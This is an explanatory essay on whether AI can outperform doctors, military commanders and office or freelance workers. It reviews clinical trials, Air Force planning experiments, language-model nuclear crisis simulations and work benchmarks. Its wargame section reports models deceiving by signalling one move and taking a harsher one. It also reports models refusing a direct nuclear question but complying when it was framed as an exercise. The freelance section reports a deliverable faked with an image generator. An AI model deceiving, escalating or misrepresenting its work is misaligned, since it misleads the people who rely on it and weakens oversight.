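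A reader replying to a blog post on AI by the oncologist Vinay Prasad raised a doubt that applies to all of these tests. Somebody has already assembled, checked and edited the case before the AI sees it, whereas real records contain old mistakes that staff have copied from note to note. The reader had seen one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. The reader also cites a study by Hager and colleagues, using the records of 2,400 real patients, in which models did far worse once they had to gather the information themselves. Those models derived from Meta's Llama 2, which is now very old. In Microsoft's gatekeeper tests, the AI has to ask for information and still wins, but the gatekeeper's answers are always relevant, legible and true to the case.

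### Treatment, long-term care and counsel

Treatment is harder to grade than diagnosis because two good doctors may prescribe differently for the same patient. So in 2025 Zeltzer and colleagues asked experienced physicians to rate advice from software and from physicians in 461 real video visits at an urgent care service in Los Angeles. Before each visit, the patient answered text questions from K Health's software, which used the answers and the patient's medical record to propose a diagnosis and treatment. The raters judged the software's advice optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' final decisions optimal in 67%. They rated 2.8% of the software's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

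The physicians on duty could open the software's advice, but nobody recorded whether they did, so the study may have compared AI alone with doctors who had AI help rather than with unaided doctors. The raters knew which advice came from which source, and K Health paid for the study. The software gives advice only when its confidence is high enough, which excludes some of the visits where it would probably have done worst. Physicians adjusted better when new information came up in conversation.

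None of this measures whether patients got better. A randomised trial from 2023 comes closer. Patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice assistant that told them how to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while patients under ordinary care took more than 56. The trial had only 16 patients in each group. Adjusting insulin also suits software unusually well, because there is only one number to change and a daily blood sugar reading shows whether the change worked. Software that is available every morning can get the dose right sooner than a doctor who sees the patient every few weeks, even if the doctor knows more.

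Trials of that kind remain scarce for the newer models. Medical Economics reports that liability, regulation and payment rules limit testing of AI alone on live patients. Some places are moving ahead anyway. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, expects autonomous AI care to take off in Utah with little regulation. In early 2026, the state began letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Renewal is a small part of treatment, since a doctor has already chosen the drug.

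Some doctors doubt that counselling patients is the part of their job safest from AI. *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026) describes how Jonathan Chen, an internist at Stanford, rehearses with a chatbot before he talks to a dying patient about a feeding tube. He plays the patient first and then the doctor, and the chatbot is so good at finding the words that it makes him uncomfortable. But good wording in a rehearsal doesn't show that a chatbot could handle the conversation at a bedside, where the patient may want to know that the person speaking has helped other people through this.

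### The claim that AI alone will beat doctors with AI

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), that large language models already rival or outperform physicians in five tasks. These are gathering information from patients, diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. They expect AI working alone to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and think a supervising doctor will probably make care worse in those workflows. Most hospitals and professional bodies assume instead that a doctor should check what the AI proposes.

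*American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming* (Landymore, 2026) describes the article as a survey of hundreds of studies. It is an opinion article that reports no new experiment, and its authors didn't have to follow the fixed rules that systematic reviews use for including studies. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser on health policy. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI medical company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, so two of the four authors would gain if health systems acted on the article.

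Their best evidence on supervision is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved the results where people alone did better than AI alone, but where AI alone did better, adding a person made the results significantly worse than the AI's own. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI by itself.

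It may seem odd that a second opinion could do harm, but a little arithmetic explains it. Suppose that the AI is right in a fraction *A* of cases. A doctor checks every answer, turns a fraction *c* of the wrong ones into right ones, and spoils a fraction *h* of the right ones. Then:

accuracy after checking = A + (1 − A)c − Ah

A doctor who corrects half of an AI's errors and wrongly overrules a tenth of its correct answers can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the corrections add 20 percentage points and the wrong overrulings subtract 6, so accuracy rises to 74%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same doctor adds 5 points and subtracts 9, so accuracy falls to 86%. The stronger AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly overrule. Checking helps only when *c*/*h* is greater than *A*/(1 − *A*),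 where *c* is the share of errors the doctor corrects, *h* is the share of correct answers the doctor overrules, and *A* is the AI's accuracy. This doctor's *c*/*h* is 5, which is above the threshold of 1.5 for the weaker AI but below the threshold of 9 for the stronger one.

Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons why doctors might fall below that line. People tend to distrust and overrule an algorithm even when told it is more accurate than they are. About three quarters of the studies on this "algorithm aversion" find it, and the effect is strongest in highly trained experts. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skill to catch its errors, as some endoscopists apparently have after working with AI that helps find bowel growths.

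The authors also cite the history of chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, teams of people and computers kept beating computers for some years, and by 2017 the computer alone was better than the best team. But both partners in a chess team can see the whole board. A doctor at the bedside may notice that the patient is confused or frightened of a relative in the room, which an AI working from the record would have no way of knowing.

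The trials in medicine give the claim mixed support. In an early randomised trial, doctors with GPT-4 reasoned no better about written cases than doctors with ordinary resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 15.5 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The *JAMA* paper describes this pattern. On a test of decisions about patient care in the *Science* study of o1, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41% and GPT-4 alone scored 42%, according to Seampoint. The doctors made almost no difference to the score on that test, as one would expect if they mostly accepted the model's answer.

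In a later trial, some clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and others formed their own before seeing it. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports average scores of 75% for clinicians with conventional resources, 82% for those who saw the AI's opinion second, 85% for those who saw it first, and 87% for the AI alone. The AI clearly helped these clinicians. Its lead over the two assisted groups was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that adding a clinician lowered the AI's score. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first also did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second, perhaps because people defend a view once they have committed to it.

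Everyone in these trials worked from the same written case, so the doctor had no facts that the AI lacked, and *c* was probably lower than it would be on a ward. The trials are a fair guide to whether a doctor in an office should double-check an AI that has read the same file, but they are weak evidence about whether a doctor who has examined the patient should be able to overrule it. Doctors could also supervise an AI without checking every answer. The AI could handle the types of case in which it has proved more accurate and pass the rest to a doctor, provided that somebody has measured which types those are.

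### Objections to the article and the authors' answer

The AMA published its own framework with the Digital Medicine Society that same week and insisted that physicians remain central to care. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies in the *JAMA* article were simulations and that others contradicted its conclusion. He pointed to a February paper, apparently the Oxford trial, in which people struggled to get what they needed from chatbots. He also questioned what was being compared, asking Owens whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, which Whyte thinks it doesn't.

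The objection about simulations is correct. The article itself says that most of the evidence comes from simulated examinations, and that a few studies since 2024 still found physicians equal to AI or better, for instance in diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disturbance. The Oxford trial is stronger evidence against the article's case than the article acknowledges, because an AI that works alone has to get its facts from the patient. Whyte's last objection doesn't address the claim about the five tasks, because a missed cancer is a failure of medicine even if medicine involves more than diagnosis. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since Whyte speaks for a profession whose work is at stake and the Khoslas are investors.

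Prasad finds the article's central claim plausible and thinks the complaints about its funding are selective, since most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. But he doubts the debate is useful, because it concerns what AI might do in some years' time rather than what doctors should do in clinic tomorrow. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, applies the standard way to assess quality, which looks separately at the structure of care, the process and the outcome for patients. Nearly all the evidence in the *JAMA* article concerns process. Drawing on decades of attempts to improve the quality of care, Ranji warns that a more accurate diagnosis ought to lead to better health, but won't if the patient can't get the treatment or doesn't take it.

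Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the same university, replied to the article in the essay *On Straw Men and Doormen*. He is enthusiastic about the technology, and KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026) sums up his view that AI is the first technology to replicate what doctors thought only they could do, including showing empathy. But in February he had already worried about the human in the loop, for a different reason from the one given in *JAMA*. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) quotes him on a question from Michelle Mello, a Stanford expert on health law, who asks whether it is fair to blame a doctor for trusting the AI the twenty-first time if it has been right the last 20 times.

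Emanuel and colleagues fear that doctors will overrule the AI too often, while Mello describes doctors who do so too rarely. In Mello's case, both *c* and *h* in the equation fall towards zero. Accuracy is then about the same as the AI's alone, but the hospital still pays for a check and the patient believes that one took place. Both problems could occur in the same hospital if doctors distrust the AI when it is new and stop reading its reasoning a year later.

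Emanuel and Baker-Butler defended the article later in August. According to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), they maintained that a doctor-AI hybrid does worse than AI alone wherever AI outperforms the doctor, but accepted that the field needs more data from real care. They and their critics therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested. They differ on whether to favour AI or doctors until those data arrive, and institutions currently favour doctors. epocrates notes that insurers have no category for care without a clinician.

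### Where each task stands on the four grades

The evidence supports a different grade for each part of the work.

| Part of the work | Best evidence for AI | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | Better ratings than primary care physicians in typed interviews with actors | Beats the average practitioner on a test |
| Diagnosis | Far more correct answers than generalists on journal cases and emergency records | Beats the average practitioner on a test |
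| Choosing tests | Lower estimated costs and higher accuracy in the same simulations | Beats the average practitioner on a test |
| Treatment | Better-rated advice in 461 real visits | Between a test and practice |
| Long-term care | Faster insulin adjustment in a small randomised trial | Better results in practice, for one narrow task |
| Physical procedures | None | None |
| Counsel | Doctors' impressions of chatbots | None yet |

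Diagnosis may well deserve the second grade, which means AI beats the best specialists on a test, but the large comparisons don't establish this because they used generalists. In another study in the *JAMA* article, o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians, also generalists, managed 15.9% on 302 of those cases. A fair comparison would give each heart case to a cardiologist and each tumour to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a broad system should be compared with a single physician or a whole hospital team.

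The next evidence on the third grade may come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Microsoft plans to let the orchestrator talk directly to emergency patients there and to compare its conclusions with doctors' independent judgements. SMARTmania reports that the study could begin within months but has no fixed date. It will test whether the orchestrator remains accurate when patients are in pain, forgetful or unsure what is relevant. Finding out whether they recover sooner would take a longer trial.

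No system is close to doing a physician's whole job unaided, but a health service might not need one that can. Prasad guesses that an oncologist spends perhaps 5% of the week talking about the end of life, and doubts that an oncologist has to do the consoling. He imagines an AI making the decisions while a local nurse, chosen for a good bedside manner, visits the patient at home. The AI would then do most of the thinking in cancer care without reaching the fourth grade.

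## Whether AI could outperform military commanders

There is much less evidence about AI in military command than in medicine, because a general may command in only one war and nobody can fight it again with a different plan to see whether the first was good. A cardiologist treats thousands of patients over a career and usually learns how they fared. Nearly all the evidence about AI in command therefore comes from exercises and games.

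A commander first has to understand where their own forces are, what the enemy has and what the enemy wants. The commander and staff then draw up plans, compare them, and allocate aircraft, troops and ammunition to the one they prefer. The commander often has to decide in a hurry, against an opponent who is trying to deceive them. They also lead people who may die carrying out the decision, and have to answer for the result. The US Air Force has tested AI on planning and allocation, and several researchers have tested how language models decide in simulated crises. Leadership and responsibility are harder to test, so arguments about them rest mostly on how armies and laws work.

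### Software against staff officers

Military planners call a candidate plan a course of action. For an air strike, it lists which aircraft attack which targets, by what route, and with which tankers, jammers and sensors in support. In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to see how much software could help. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first as a two-week event where programmers from industry and the Air Force built tools alongside serving personnel.

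| Experiment | People | Software | Usable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people, according to the Air Force |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some of the software's plans would not have worked |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | People 48%, best tool 97% |

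In the second experiment, planners had to plan strikes on a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software worked about 400 times as fast as the staff. But a general on the project told reporters that its mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and subtle mistakes take more expertise to catch. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with an enthusiastic official press release. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (2025), written for the Air Force, put the software's accuracy "on par" with people's, although one tool's solutions were valid only 70% of the time before correction.

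Producing plans this quickly makes them much harder to check. Henley reports over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each of 6,000 plans would need 100 hours. Either another program has to do most of the checking, or the officer has to trust the software's ranking and look at only a few of the top plans.

The third experiment produced the figures that best support AI. Six companies and one military team built tools, and personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem, such as rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base and protecting a disabled naval vessel that was drifting. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically sound, compared with 48% of the plans from the people as a group. A fairer comparison would have been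 between the best tool and the best crew, or between the average tool and the average crew.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took people outside their training and gave them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants normally work with classified data on real weapons, but the experiment used unclassified approximations. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, which people tended to forget under pressure but the best software retained. Before the test, the company with the best tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could read them.

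Remembering a briefing well is an advantage, since staff officers in wartime also have to absorb unfamiliar documents while tired. But the test used narrow problems, and the participants were not the best planners available. In terms of the four grades, DASH 3 shows AI beating average practitioners on a test. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

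In May 2026 the Air Force connected three of those steps in a larger experiment called MASH. According to Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the first tool recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and the third added the supporting forces. The tools came from different companies, but a government-owned program joined them into a single system. One captain said that his team had needed 50 to 60 minutes for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six. Some of that gain may have come from practice, and the developers sat behind the teams and changed the tools in response to complaints. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the analysis was still going on and did not say what share of the plans was usable.

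The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, with rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Henley reports no performance figures in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. In the same article, Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would test a commander better, but the answers would be much harder to mark.

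The experiments also provide little evidence of how well AI can understand a situation, because the organisers supplied most of the facts. In a war, reports arrive late, contradict one another, and sometimes come from the enemy. In 2025, the simulation could not fully include the weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays themselves.

Some evidence has come from combat. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports this claim from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the Air Force's special operations command. Conley was in a position to know how crews used the tool, but his remark is his own estimate, and counting the aircraft saved would require knowing how many the enemy would have shot down without it.

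### Language models in simulated crises

In the main early comparison with experts, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), national security experts and language models played the same game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on the set-up, particularly whether the researchers had a model act out a discussion between team members or only asked it for the team's decision. The simulated team members barely engaged with one another, and changing their backgrounds did not alter decisions in the way that real backgrounds do. The models are long out of date, but the comparison with people remains valuable because most later studies lack one.

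In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other. Each game was a whole crisis between two rival nuclear powers, with a model leading each side. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

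The models could deceive. Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but went further than it had signalled once the crisis turned nuclear. The models could also misjudge an opponent badly. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, because its rivals exploited its restraint. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these games, Gemini noted that GPT's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, predicted restraint anyway, and lost to a nuclear attack. Payne warns that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. There were also only a few games of each kind.

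In about 650 moves, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when they were losing. Their nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. Real leaders have used concessions to end crises, as when President Kennedy secretly agreed in 1962 to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement over Cuba. A commander who can't consider such a step lacks an important ability, but no people played Payne's game, so nobody knows how often they would have conceded under its rules.

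Two follow-ups in August 2026 used simpler decisions. In one of them, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from a Washington think tank and the data company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios. They asked every version of each question five times, with the options in random order. In the 76 escalation scenarios, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

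This seems to contradict Payne, who found that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, it would happen in about 47% of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models had been through a worsening crisis and could lose, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked isolated questions. The two studies also used partly different models.

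Jensen and colleagues also found that all five answers were the same on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a conventional or peaceful option in others. An operator could make the advice more consistent by running a model a hundred times and taking the most common answer, which is impractical with a general. But a narrow majority for a nuclear threat would be a poor reason to make one. Officers might be just as inconsistent as the models, but the study collected no human answers for comparison.

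The other follow-up, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory, with no possible retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English about the same military position.

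### What a simulation can establish

Simulations are good at finding a model's faults, such as never conceding or giving different advice in different languages, before anybody relies on it. Unlike historians, developers can also repeat a crisis hundreds of times and change one detail.

These games are much less able to show that a model has good judgement, because the designer decides what follows from each move. A threat gains ground if the rules reward it. Payne's games almost always ended in a knockout, so a model that gave up some territory to end the crisis would have been heading for defeat, though a real government might regard the same outcome as a success. High win rates in his tournament therefore show that a model played well by those rules, and Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

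The models may also behave differently because they are in a game. Touchent found that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic exercise. A model that launches in an exercise might refuse in a real crisis, or might follow a real order that somebody had disguised as an exercise.

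Military wargames have similar limits. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said in November 2026 that the Air Force does not really know how to include the fog of war (uncertainty about what is happening), even for its own side (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He hopes that AI personas of commanders will help. But an AI commander that trained against unrealistic personas would learn to beat opponents unlike real commanders.

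### Why winning at games is only partial evidence

Computers have beaten top players at several games that resemble parts of command. Chess requires planning ahead against an opponent. Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker. StarCraft II, a video game, adds an economy, a large map and decisions in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's highest league, also in 2019. Payne notes that programs have also surpassed people at a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to one another.

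These results show that a machine can bluff and allocate forces under uncertainty. But the programs learned under conditions that war doesn't provide. A chess program knows what every move does, while a commander may not know whether a bridge will hold a tank. Game programs can also practise on a huge scale, and AlphaStar's early versions each played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft. Nobody can replay a real campaign, and a simulator helps only as far as it resembles the next war. Finally, every game gives the program a clear result to learn from. In a war, capturing a city might count as a success for a year and then turn out to have prolonged the fighting.

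Some military tasks are much closer to games than others. A missile's flight follows known physics, engineers can simulate an interception millions of times, and everybody agrees on whether it succeeded. The same is partly true of scheduling tankers, or of matching aircraft to targets as in DASH 2. AI is likely to surpass specialists in such tasks first. It has fewer advantages in deciding whether to fight for a province, because that depends on what the enemy's government would accept and what the public at home would tolerate.

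Even in a game, a program that beats every champion may have a weakness that ordinary play doesn't expose. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program that normally beats the best professionals. He used a tactic that another computer program had found by searching for ways to defeat the Go program. An enemy's planners would have good reason to search for weaknesses in an AI commander in the same way.

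### A better plan that does not arrive

A plan is also useless if the units don't receive it. Jamming, damaged relays and radio silence can cut units off from headquarters, even if nobody attacks the data centre.

Suppose that an AI in a distant data centre directs a number of battalions and sends each one new orders every hour. A battalion with up-to-date orders achieves its task 90% of the time. If its own commander decides, with less information about the wider battle, it succeeds 60% of the time. A battalion that has lost contact and keeps following its last order succeeds only 20% of the time, because the enemy has moved. These numbers are invented, but they make the trade-off visible. If battalions are in contact for a fraction *q* of the time, then:

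success under central control = 0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)

Delegated command succeeds 60% of the time, whether or not the radio works. Central control does better only if *q* is above about 57%. A third option is to follow the AI when the radio works and let the battalion commander decide when it doesn't. The success rate is then 0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*).

| Time in contact | Central control | Delegated command | AI with local command as a fallback |
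|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 76% | 60% | 84% |
| 60% | 62% | 60% | 78% |
| 40% | 48% | 60% | 72% |
| 20% | 34% | 60% | 66% |

The mixed arrangement works at least as well as either alternative, however good or bad communications are. Many armies already use a similar approach called mission command, in which a senior officer explains the purpose of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates. An army with poor communications can therefore still use a central AI's plans, as long as its units can operate without the AI.

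The fallback column holds only if battalion commanders remain competent. If they spend a year carrying out a machine's orders, they may get worse at improvising, just as some endoscopists apparently lost skill after working with AI. Coordinated attacks are also more fragile than the table shows. If an attack needs three battalions to receive a change of plan, and each has an independent 80% chance of receiving it, all three will get it only 51% of the time. The operator could send a smaller model with each battalion, which would keep working without a link but would know only what that battalion could tell it.

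### Whether speed across a theatre outweighs the limits

A supporter of AI command could accept these limits and still expect the side with AI to win. Human staffs divide a theatre, the whole area in which a war takes place, among sectors and services that know little about one another's plans. One system could consider every aircraft, ship and depot together. It might find that a tanker assigned to a minor raid in the north would make a major attack possible in the south, and propose moving it in time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that he wants computers to go through every combination of air, space, cyber and other operations and give the right commander the best choices.

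On this view, no single plan has to be brilliant. If one side revises its plans every minute and its enemy takes 20 minutes, the faster side can exploit the enemy's mistakes before the enemy notices them. Over weeks of fighting, many small gains could matter more than the occasional bad order. The Air Force's results partly support this argument, since a tool whose plans were valid only 70% of the time could still produce far more valid plans per hour than people could.

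One reply is that carrying out a plan often takes longer than making it. It also involves what Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called "friction", the breakdowns, delays and misunderstandings that make simple things difficult. If a staff takes 19 minutes to plan a strike and the crews need three hours to arm, fuel and fly, cutting the planning to one minute shortens the whole process by only about 9%. The gain is much greater in missile defence, where the decision may take up most of the available time. Speed can also make accidents more dangerous. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 twice chose an extreme option short of all-out nuclear war, and simulated accidents turned both choices into all-out war. A side that responds within a minute leaves little time to find out that the other side's move was a mistake.

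An adapting enemy would also reduce the advantage. Niewood said adversaries may think and apply technology differently, and according to Losey he agreed that simulating decision-making would be especially useful in China's case, because it has fought no major regional war recently that Americans could observe. The enemy would also learn once fighting began. Instances of one model share the same weaknesses, so a deception that worked against one might work along the whole front. The operator could retrain the model or mix several models, but would first have to realise what was going wrong.

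There have been few large modern wars, and the records rarely show what would have happened under a different plan. This shortage of data limits human generals too, and a model can at least read far more military history than any of them. The shortage is therefore a better reason to distrust a claim that AI has surpassed the best commanders than to conclude that it can't.

Even an AI that planned better than human commanders could not do the whole job alone. Soldiers take risks partly because they trust officers who share those risks, and an AI in a data centre can't share them. This matters most in a platoon and less at higher levels of command. Few soldiers ever meet their theatre commander, and an order that AI wrote and a general signed would look to them like any other. AI could therefore do much of a senior commander's thinking while people continued to lead.

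The general's signature has legal consequences too. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Courts can punish commanders who order war crimes, and in many cases those who fail to prevent them, but they can't punish a model. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the DASH experiments, promised SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker." Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues.

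Keeping that promise would reduce the speed that makes AI attractive. A commander who has 30 seconds to approve a plan can't check its assumptions about fuel, weather and civilians, and may approve whatever the software ranks first. If the commander takes 20 minutes to check the plan properly, most of the time saved in DASH 3 is lost. A government could let the system give orders within agreed limits, for example against incoming missiles but not against cities. It would still have to decide which person is responsible when the system makes a mistake within those limits.

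## What tests in other professions show

Wars are rare, but companies commission reports, designs and programs every day, and researchers can give an AI system a job that a professional has already finished. In most professions, they can therefore test the practice premise on tasks that are much closer to paid work than a military exercise is to war. AI matches experienced professionals in some of these tests and fails at most of the work in others, and the same model can get both results.

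### Office and freelance work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on a wide range of office work. The researchers, all at OpenAI, picked 44 occupations done mostly on a computer, from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

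When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. This is the company's figure for its own model on its own test, and it includes ties as well as wins. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 Pro led with 74% in February 2026, 60 points were wins and 14 were ties. The AI also had to match only one experienced professional per task, who may not have been among the best in the field. On the four grades, GDPval shows AI beating ordinary practitioners on a test, though one that is closer to real work than an exam is.

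*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly freelancers working for paying clients. One client wanted a 3D model of some earbuds with five animations, and another wanted an arrangement of *Singin' in the Rain* for particular instruments. The AI receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the human's.

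The best system at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the latest results, 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, or about 38 and 15 projects out of 240. The newer models also had better resources, including more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticise drafts, so better models account for only part of the rise.

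| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them | Freelancers had already done most of them for clients |
| Usual output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, graphic design |
| Human working time | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Judgement | Which piece of work is better, if either? | Would a client accept the AI's work as at least equal? |
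| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

The length of the freelance projects does not seem to be the main obstacle for the models. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, it found that the models succeeded at least as often on long ones as on short ones. The projects did take people four times as long on average, but a few very long ones raise that average, and half took less than 11.5 hours.

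Missing context can't explain the gap either. Brand and Burnham point out that in both tests the AI gets everything it needs at the start. Office workers often have to find out what the client wants, which spreadsheet is current, and who has to approve the result. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the instructions left out some context. This is a reason to expect both scores to overstate how well a model would do in an actual job.

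The kind of output most affects how well models do. GDPval mainly calls for documents, which language models are good at producing and can check by rereading. Mazeika and colleagues chose projects whose results an evaluator could see or hear in a web browser, which favoured design, video and music. To check and correct an animation, a worker has to watch it, notice that a wheel turns the wrong way, and find the right control in the editing program. Models were poor at all of this. One system submitted an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. In roughly 400 evaluations of the systems tested at launch, 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files; some had more than one fault.

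An evaluator may have to open a project's files to find a failure. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was bare and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do such checks, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%.

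The client's standard probably accounts for only some of the gap. In both tests, people compare the AI's work with a professional's. GDPval's graders took more than an hour over each comparison and the freelance evaluators about 11 minutes, so closer inspection doesn't explain the lower scores in the freelance test. However, a client is harsher on incomplete work. A client can't use half a floor plan, while a grader might prefer a well-argued report even if it lacks an appendix.

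Neither test includes work with colleagues or repeated conversations with a client. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with very high scores would change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. For the practice premise, the two results suggest that AI's skill at written work carries over quite well to realistic assignments, but is a poor predictor of how well it does visual or audio work.

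### Software, and the trouble with time horizons

Programming is the field where AI companies have the most experience using their own products, and where researchers most often describe ability as a length of time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, popularised this measure, which it calls a time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person four hours. The model may finish such a task in ten minutes. A 50% success rate may be useless to an employer who needs reliable work.

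The method needs tasks that are too long for the model. If the model succeeds at nearly every task in the test, its success rate never falls to 50% within the data, and researchers can give only a lower limit for the task length at which it would. Long tasks are expensive to create because somebody has to pay skilled people to do them.

A horizon also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. GPT-5.5 solved 73.1% of the problems in Expert-SWE, OpenAI's internal set of long programming tasks, which take human experts about 20 hours on average, according to Itdaily's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. On that set alone, its horizon would probably be longer than 20 hours. Yet it failed at about 94% of the freelance projects, half of which took people less than 11.5 hours.

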